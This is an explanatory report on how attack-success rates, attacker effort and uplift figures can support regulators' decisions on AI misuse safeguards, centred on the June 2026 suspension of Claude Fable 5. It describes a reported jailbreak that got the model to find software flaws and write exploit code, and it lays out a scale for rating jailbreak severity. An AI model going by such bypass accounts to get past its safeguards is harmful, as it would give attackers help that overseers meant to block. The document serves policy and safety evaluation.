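# What statistical claims about AI misuse safeguards can support a regulator's decision

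## Regulators' decisions and the test of proportionality

Misuse safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to cause serious harm. The company that builds a model may train it to refuse harmful requests. A classifier, a second program that reads the conversation, may block the model's answer. The company may also close the accounts of people who keep trying to misuse the model. Regulators worry most about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and large cyberattacks.

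Safeguards fail some of the time, so regulators have to decide whether a model that relies on them may stay on the market, and on what terms. Most of their evidence consists of numbers that measure how often attacks succeed, how long it takes to find a successful attack, and how much the model helps an attacker. The law, however, is written in terms of unacceptable risk, serious concern, and measures that go no further than needed. Much of the argument about safeguards concerns how to judge from the numbers whether these legal standards are met.

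### Safeguards and bypasses

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body for advanced models, sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, apply to people who have access to the model. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and account bans, keep people out. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two groups effective as attackers learn. Protection against theft of the model itself is a separate matter, usually called security.

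A jailbreak, or bypass, is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Bypasses vary widely in strength. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. A partial bypass works only for some requests, works only some of the time, or produces less useful answers. People tend to say that a model "has been jailbroken" in either case, so a regulator can't tell from that phrase alone how strong the bypass is.

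Developers look for bypasses with red teams, which are people or programs authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The AI Security Institute recommends that a developer first write down what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. For example, a usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence on them, plans regular retests as new jailbreaks appear, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

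The first step, defining a threat model, is easy to skip, but the later steps depend on it. A threat model describes who might attack, with what skill and resources, and what harm they seek. Without one, there is no standard for judging a test result, since a safeguard that stops a curious teenager for a month might stop a funded team of chemists for only an afternoon. The last step is weak because the developer judges its own work. To address this, the Institute recommends that outside parties see the justification and criticize it.

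### From a bypass to harm

For a jailbreak to cause harm, someone must find a bypass, get help that is accurate and complete enough to be useful, become able to do more because of that help, and then carry out a harmful act. Any of these steps can fail. For example, the answer may be wrong, the attacker may have known it already, or the attacker may never obtain the materials.

Developers report three kinds of number, each covering part of the path from a safeguard bypass to harm. The attack success rate is the share of prohibited requests that a test counts as fulfilled, under a stated number of attempts. It is evidence of whether a bypass exists and whether it yields useful help. Its reliability on usefulness depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack, because a lenient judge will count confident nonsense as a success. Attacker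 effort is the time, money, skill or number of attempts needed to get past a safeguard, and it is evidence of who will find a bypass at all. Uplift is the difference the model's help makes, measured by how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than without it. Whether anyone then acts depends on how many people want to do harm and what other obstacles they face, which no test of a model can measure.

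In statistics, an estimand is the quantity in the world that a measurement is meant to estimate. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of 500 test requests succeeded. That figure is exact for those 500 requests, but the regulator's estimand may be the chance that a determined person with a month to spare gets complete, working help with a weapon. The 2% could be far too low as an estimate of that chance, because the person can try repeatedly and copy methods from others. It could also be far too high, if the test requests were easier than the steps on which a real attack depends.

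Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is what the attacker could use if this model were unavailable, such as web search or other AI models. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds beyond that baseline. To find out how much risk the safeguards need to prevent, developers test the unsafeguarded model, which is the same model with its misuse safeguards switched off. If even that version gives an attacker nothing beyond the baseline, bypassing the safeguards poses little danger to the public.

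The expected number of extra attacks in a year is the number of people who try, multiplied by the share who get useful help past the safeguards, multiplied by the rise in their chance of carrying out an attack. In an invented example, 1,000 people try in a year, one in twenty gets through, and the help raises their chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. That gives 0.01 extra attacks a year, or an average of one a century. Halving either the share who get through or the rise in their chance of success halves the total, and if either is zero, the total is zero however large the other is.

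Multiplying the average chance of defeating a safeguard by the average gain from the model's help may overstate the risk. People who can defeat a good safeguard are often skilled, and skilled people may gain the least from the model's help. Once a skilled person publishes the method, beginners can use it too, and this reason for lowering the estimate no longer applies.

The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. It measures part of the burden the safeguard imposes, which also matters in law.

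### What a regulator can decide

A regulator with a test result in hand has roughly five courses open:

- ask for more evidence, for instance a longer test or access to the unsafeguarded model;
- order a fix, such as a better classifier, and a retest afterwards;
- attach conditions, so that the developer may offer the model only to vetted customers, say, or only with closer monitoring;
- suspend, whether by blocking a release or by taking a model off the market, as in the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which turned on a single demonstrated bypass;
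- approve, by a formal decision or by doing nothing.

A regulator's possible decisions include doing nothing. Where no law requires permission before release, a regulator who waits for evidence permits the model for the time being, whereas under a licensing system, waiting keeps the model off the market.

The courses of action also differ in how easily a regulator can undo them. If a regulator suspends a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can later restore the service within hours. Approving the release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, is close to permanent, because the company cannot get the copies back and a later suspension stops only new downloads from the official source.

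### The three steps of proportionality

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law that limits the restrictions an authority may impose. The Court of Justice gave a standard formulation in *Fedesa* (1990), when it upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. A measure must be appropriate and necessary for its legitimate aim, the authority must choose the least onerous of the appropriate measures available, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. American law has no general test of this kind, but the same three questions come up under other names, and they help clarify what a piece of evidence is for.

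The first step is suitability, which is whether the restriction would reduce the harm. To judge this, the regulator needs to know whether the model gives attackers any uplift over the baseline, meaning help they couldn't get elsewhere. An attack success rate doesn't measure that. Even if the rate is 100%, withdrawing the model may achieve little if attackers can download equally good help for free. The legal bar is still fairly low, because a measure can be suitable if it contributes to its aim without achieving it alone. This rule is sound, since otherwise every developer could argue that attackers would switch to another model, and no regulator could act first.

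At the step of necessity, the regulator has to consider whether a milder measure would work as well. The most important measurement here is attacker effort before and after a proposed fix. For example, a new classifier might raise the time needed to find a universal jailbreak from two hours to two hundred. Strictly, no fix can match withdrawal, which brings misuse of that model through the company's own service to zero. The comparison makes sense only against a stated level of protection, such as "a person without specialist training should not get through within a month". Unless the regulator has stated such a level, it cannot judge whether the fix is enough, and the developer cannot show that it is.

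The last step weighs the harm a safeguard would prevent against the burdens it would impose. This requires estimates of the probability of each step from bypass to harm, and of how severe the harm would be. It also requires estimates of how many people use the model lawfully, what they would lose, and how many legitimate requests a stricter safeguard would block. Uncertainty is greatest at this step because errors in every earlier estimate carry into the result.

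### Two errors and the burden of proof

A regulator can go wrong by restricting a model that was safe enough or by permitting one that was not. The first error harms the developer and everyone who used the model for honest work, including the biologists and security engineers whose questions most resemble an attacker's. The second harms the victims of an attack, who may have had nothing to do with the model. Better evidence reduces both errors. For a given body of evidence, a stricter rule wrongly permits fewer models but wrongly restricts more.

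Decision theory gives a threshold for restricting a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model's risk is unacceptable, *C* the harm from wrongly restricting it and *L* the harm from wrongly permitting it. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C* from restricting and *p* × *L* from permitting, so restricting is better when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If a wrong permission is nine times as bad as a wrong restriction, the threshold is 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. People who agree on *p* may still disagree about suspending a model because they assign different values to *L*.

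Courts and statutes assign a burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and a standard of proof, which determines how convincing the evidence has to be. Uncertainty in statistical evidence is often reported as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from test data by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the test. A wider interval means more uncertainty about the true value.

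Suppose a regulator considers a safeguard adequate if fewer than 1% of prohibited requests get through. A red team makes 100 independent requests and none succeeds. A 95% interval starting at zero then extends to about 3%. If the developer must prove that the rate is below 1%, it fails, because the data are compatible with a rate of 2%. If the regulator must prove that the rate is above 1%, it fails too, because the data are also compatible with zero. Whether the model can stay on the market therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. About 300 requests without a success would lower the upper end of the interval to 1%, so asking for more evidence is sometimes the least burdensome of the five courses. But the interval accounts only for sampling error, and not for a red team less able than the real attackers or for mistakes in judging which requests succeeded.

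### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, mostly through its AI Office.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when the provider's information is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code, and a provider that refuses faces fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Article 93 lets the Commission act on the findings. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may, "where necessary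 and appropriate", request that the provider take steps to comply with certain duties; mitigate the risk, if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"; or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The provision is oddly drafted because it requires a serious and substantiated concern for mitigation but sets no condition for the most severe measures beyond its opening words. Read literally, it would let the Commission recall a model with less justification than it would need to order a better classifier. That reading is very unlikely to be right, given the general principle of proportionality, and Lawfare describes withdrawal as the extreme end of a power that begins with noncompliance or serious systemic risk. The power is too new for the EU courts to have settled the point.

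A recital to the Act, in the copy at Springlex (2024), also gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under that article, an authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and, unless the matter is urgent, give the company at least ten working days to be heard. A provider can also offer commitments during a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Many disputes about bypasses may well end this way, with a binding fix but no finding on how dangerous the bypass was.

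A code of practice with a chapter on safety and security sets out how a provider might meet its duties. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool. The chapter's drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), state among its objectives in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

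The code puts the burden on the developer. Measure 4.2 commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add mitigations and assess again, and hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The determination must include a safety margin for weak testing and for the chance that attackers circumvent the safeguards. In their report to the AI Office, developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A new universal jailbreak would be an obvious example.

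Before release, the developer must satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable and justify that conclusion to the AI Office. If the Commission wants to order mitigation later, the burden is on the Commission to show a substantiated concern. A middling test result could be too weak to support either the developer's justification or the Commission's order.

The code sets demanding requirements for method but leaves numbers largely open. Samwald and colleagues require safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking as an example, but give no figure for what counts as sufficient. Risk estimates may be percentages or words such as "moderate". Developers define their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria and must justify them. An appendix in the Future of Life Institute copy requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.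 Evaluations must also match the abilities of the relevant misuse actors and test safeguards more deeply the more the acceptance decision depends on them. Lighter duties apply to a model similar to one already accepted as safe.

The code's rules on theft define the outside attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. The measure on misuse safeguards gives no such figures. Each developer must take its attacker from its own risk scenarios, so two companies can report the same attacker effort and call it enough while judging it against different attackers.

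The code's recitals endorse both proportionality and the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before science has fully established it. EU courts have worked out over decades how the two fit together, mostly in cases about food, feed and medicines. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although nobody had conclusively proved that it spread resistance to humans. The court held that an authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, one based on conjecture without scientific support, but may act on a risk that the available data adequately support, even if its extent remains uncertain. It also held that experts assess the risk and political institutions decide what level of risk is unacceptable, but that those institutions may not require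 zero risk.

By analogy, *Pfizer* would let an AI regulator act without proof of every step from bypass to harm. A verified universal jailbreak, together with decent evidence that the unsafeguarded model gives real uplift, looks like enough, even if nobody knows how many attackers there are. Acting on a bypass alone is harder to justify, because it proves that the safeguard failed, but the harm remains conjecture until someone shows that the model's help is useful to an attacker.

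In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), the same court annulled Commission decisions withdrawing approval from several appetite suppressants. It reasoned that an applicant must prove a new medicine is safe and effective, but once the medicine is approved, the authority must show that grounds for withdrawal exist. The authority needs solid and convincing evidence that reasonably raises doubts, even if the evidence does not resolve them. The Court of Justice later upheld the annulment on a different ground, the Commission's lack of competence, so the earlier reasoning about proof carries less weight. AI models also differ from medicines in that the AI Act requires no approval before sale.

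Courts give authorities wide discretion over complex technical assessments, but they still review the evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the conclusions drawn from it. The last check is the hardest for safeguard statistics to pass, because an attack success rate can be accurate without supporting a conclusion about harm.

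### The United States

No federal statute in force sets up a general regulator for AI models. The strongest existing power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad, or discloses controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. The department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. Congress declared in the act that the government should use export controls only after full consideration of their economic impact and only to the extent necessary, which closely resembles the second step of proportionality.

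A company has little chance of enforcing those words in court. The act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which American judges normally strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or lack support in the evidence. A company can still bring constitutional claims or claim that the department acted wholly outside its powers, but the second kind of claim is narrow. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile maker argued that the department could not put it on a trade blacklist over alleged human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington said that such a challenge must show the violation of a clear and mandatory limit, and it found none.

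A department that relied on a weak statistic for an export order would therefore rarely have to defend the statistic before a judge. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) objects in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits" and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The speech argument has some precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It is much less clear whether the protection extends to a model's parameters or its answers, and how far it would restrain an order based on national security.

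The states instead regulate what developers disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

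The definition sets a baseline by excluding risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a large general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website under this exception, but not a rival's chatbot.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state keep a model off the market. To win a penalty, the state would have to show that a company's claim about its safeguards was misleading, but not that the model was dangerous. A headline success rate that left out the attacks that worked might count as misleading.

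New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Several proposals in Congress would go much further, but none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so inconclusive evidence would keep the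 model off the market.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on October 16, would put nearly the whole burden of proof on the government. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safeguard tests and uplift trials can show that an attack has become easier, but not when somebody will try one. To prove imminence, the government might need intelligence about actual plotters, and by then a suspension could come too late to matter. The draft would at least let a judge examine the evidence, which export control law mostly prevents. A bill could keep this judicial review without requiring the government to prove that the risk is imminent.

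### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute may have the most experienced public testers of safeguards, but they have almost no law to apply. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on November 18, points out that the Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. That cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If the Institute reports a universal jailbreak and the developer thinks the risk is tolerable, nothing further may happen.

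The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Others include the lack of independent verification of safety claims, of safety evidence before release, and of power to restrict or halt deployment, as well as weak safeguards for irreversible releases. Parliament could order every developer to submit its success rates and uplift trials before release, but until somebody defines acceptable risk, no official could say whether the results were good enough.

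The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insists that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable, with researchers informing the decision. This is close to the division of labor in *Pfizer* but quite different from the EU's code, under which developers write their own acceptance criteria. The committee's position is stronger, at least in principle, because a red team cannot measure how much risk the public should bear for the sake of a useful product, and a company that profits from the product is badly placed to decide. The practical argument for the EU's approach is that developers can revise a threshold in weeks, while legislatures cannot.

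On November 30 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave members of Parliament four principles for AI: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification of how developers manage those risks, and the use of AI for good. The committee's chair transcribed the session in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Independent verification, perhaps by experts working inside the companies, would improve the numbers a regulator sees, but none of the four principles sets an acceptable level of risk to compare those numbers with.

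## A single demonstrated bypass: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the United States government forced the American company Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, off the market after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. The government had no agreed standard for judging such a jailbreak, and much of the dispute that followed was about how much one report can prove.

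### From release to return

On June 9 Anthropic released two products that run on the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers and other safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic had repeatedly called models of this class too good at hacking for general release, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (Fortune, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved its release.

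Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had already told the company about the bypass. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

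Accounts differ on how much chance Anthropic had to respond on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everybody by about 10 p.m.

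Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than the bypass, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Reuters also reported experts' doubts that export law covers models people use remotely. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Semafor reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the Fable jailbreak. If that suspicion influenced the order, part of the case for the order was unrelated to Fable 5's safeguards, and no test of those safeguards could have confirmed the suspicion or ruled it out.

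Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass. A US official later told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, and the company made more.

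On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. In a post quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

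### The evidence and who saw it

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, the company described the flaws as minor and previously known. It also complained that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

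Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and helped start the practice of paying researchers who report software flaws. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison 2026). According to Techzine, she also said she was the only outside expert to have read the report. More than 80 security executives and experts, later more than 100, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. If Moussouris was the only outside reader, the other signatories had to rely on what she and Anthropic told them about the report. Their number is therefore weak evidence about its contents, although many of them would know from their own work what other models can do.

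Neither Amazon nor the government has published the report. Nobody has said publicly how many attempts the researchers made, how many failed, or whether they tried the technique on more dangerous tasks. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but it has not released the results. The number of bypasses is also uncertain. Anthropic understood that the government had received one, while a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, refers to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model.

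### Serious, minor, or no bypass at all

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, set out the administration's case in a June 13 post on X, which Tom's Hardware summarizes in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating the consumer product from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so he found it hard to see a bypass that let people operate Mythos as anything but serious.

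An administration official also addressed the objection that every AI model has jailbreaks, telling Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. This distinction is reasonable, because the same weakness may matter much more in one product than in another.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had not unlocked any of those rarer abilities. It tested other models and reported that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it. Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying, arguing that no company could release a new model if a narrow bypass were enough for a recall.

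Anthropic says a bypass can be real but minor because Fable 5's classifiers have what it calls a safety margin. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. A user who defeats a classifier may therefore get only harmless help that it would otherwise have blocked, and Anthropic put the Amazon finding in this category.

Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a bypass. Security workers find, fix and test flaws every day, and in her view Fable 5 had helped with that work, which was "the model working as intended". She warned that blocking such help would hurt defenders more than attackers.

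A jailbreak gets help that a model's safeguards *should* have blocked, so much of this disagreement is about what Fable 5 was supposed to block. In July Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity work into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign. Finding flaws that other tools can already find counts as low-risk dual use, which fits the company's account of the Amazon report. But developing exploits counts as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 should block, with no exception for easy ones. Anthropic could fairly say that the exploit code did no harm if much weaker models write it too, but the company's published policy gave the government some grounds for calling that output a failure of the safeguards.

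The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company's opening position was that this was "not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the matter. Both accounts may be accurate if Anthropic spent the first hours disputing the severity. Whether it refused matters for necessity, the second step of proportionality, because the government has a milder option than suspension when a developer is willing to act.

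### What one demonstration proves

A successful demonstration proves that at least one bypass exists, which would refute any claim that a safeguard can't be beaten. Anthropic had made no such claim, and had said at launch that full resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. To judge the risk, officials also needed to know how often the technique works, how many tasks it works on, how hard it was to find, and what it adds to an attacker's abilities.

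The success rate implied by a single bypass depends on the number of attempts. If researchers try once and succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If they succeed once in 1,000 attempts, it runs from almost zero to about 0.6%. Either result can lead to the headline that researchers have jailbroken the model. A low rate is less reassuring if the failures happened while researchers were searching for a technique, because a person who has found one that works can reuse and share it.

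People outside the small group that has seen the evidence don't know how broad this bypass is. The demonstration covered several flaws but essentially one kind of work, and success at that work doesn't imply that the same technique would produce ransomware. Both Anthropic and Moussouris stressed how simple the demonstrated work was, which supports their argument about harm. But if the technique was also easy to find, the safeguard was weak at that point, and the public was protected only because the work it had been blocking was harmless.

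Added harm is the hardest of these to judge because the demonstration used easy flaws, which weak and strong models will both find. So neither Amazon's result nor Anthropic's retests on the same flaws can prove whether the technique releases the abilities of Mythos. A more informative experiment would test whether the bypass lets Fable 5 find difficult flaws that Mythos 5 finds and other models miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it reports no such experiment in its posts. A later section covers how to compare models fairly.

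How far a demonstration should change an official's opinion depends on how much more often testers get such a result from inadequate safeguards than from adequate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's safeguards are inadequate, and that skilled testers find some narrow bypass in 99% of inadequate safeguards and 90% of adequate ones. The odds of inadequacy start at 1 to 4, the finding multiplies them by 99/90, or 1.1, and the probability rises to only about 22%. Suppose instead that the testers find a universal jailbreak within a week, which happens with 80% of inadequate safeguards but only 5% of adequate ones. That finding multiplies the original odds by 16 and raises the probability to 80%.

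A government that greatly fears a cyberattack might consider 22% high enough to justify suspension. Under the rule, restriction is better when the probability exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*), so an official who thinks a wrong permission is five times as bad as a wrong restriction should restrict above about 17%. But the same official should then have opposed the release at 20%, before Amazon found anything. The argument for suspension then comes almost entirely from the model's abilities, and the bypass only drew attention to it.

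The best defense of the order is that it gave CAISI time to reproduce the finding and try it on harder tasks. A short suspension for that purpose would have been easy to reverse and might have prevented a disaster. This defense gets weaker with each day that the suspension outlasts the testing. It also fits poorly with a demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass. No known model meets that standard, so a regulator can't use it to tell safer products from more dangerous ones.

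### Blocking one technique 99% of the time

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behavior in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining few the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had earlier judged an attempted fix inadequate, which gives its approval of the final one some weight, but the public has only Anthropic's account of that approval.

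The 99% figure is an estimate of the block rate for one known technique. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials, how much they varied, or the block rate before the fix. Establishing a rate above 99% would again take about 300 independent trials without a failure. The trials should also include variations the developer did not use in training, since a classifier may learn to recognize the examples in a report but miss slightly altered ones.

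A 99% block rate also offers less protection when people can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent, and a company that notices 99 blocked requests may close the account. The protection therefore depends partly on monitoring, which the block rate doesn't measure.

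A regulator also can't use the rate for known techniques as the rate for new ones. Suppose that attackers use the reported technique in 20% of their attempts, where it always works, and other techniques in the remaining 80%, where they succeed one time in ten. Overall, 28% of attempts succeed. After a fix that stops 99% of the reported technique, about 8% do. Once attackers notice and use only the other techniques, the share rises to 10%. In this hypothetical case, the fix has cut successful attacks by almost two-thirds, but the safeguard as a whole blocks 90% of attempts, which nobody could have calculated from the 99% figure alone.

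The 99% figure does little to justify lifting the order, whichever side is right about the bypass. If Anthropic is right that the technique unlocked only help that other models give freely, blocking it prevented almost no harm, and the company admits that the new classifier flags more innocent requests during routine coding. If Sacks is right that the technique opened a way to a cyberweapon, the government needed evidence about techniques that Amazon had not reported, because blocking one technique is little evidence that others are blocked. CAISI's wider testing may have supplied that evidence, but the published documents don't show what the testing covered or what result would have been good enough.

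### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its program for giving selected organizations access to Mythos. In early July it published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

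An assessor scores a jailbreak on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the assessor considers | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
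| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the provisional level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the technique has revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. Mitchell reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) that the draft's examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a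 database attack that common tutorials already teach, rated CJS-0.

Two hypothetical bypasses could have the same total score but need different responses. The first gives expert-level help with attacks on one type of industrial software. A specialist found it after months of work and reported it in confidence, and it needs many retries. It might score 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, a total of 6. The second gives beginners modest help with several common tasks, works fairly reliably, and takes some searching to find. It might score 1, 2, 2 and 1, also a total of 6, so both get the same provisional level. A government would probably want to warn the operators of the industrial software about the first at once, while a routine fix might be enough for the second. An assessor could use discretion to raise the first one's level, but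 couldn't tell from the total that this was needed.

Capability gain is measured against existing tools, so it measures marginal risk. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output scores zero. A severity level therefore needs a date, because it can become outdated as other tools improve, even if the model doesn't change.

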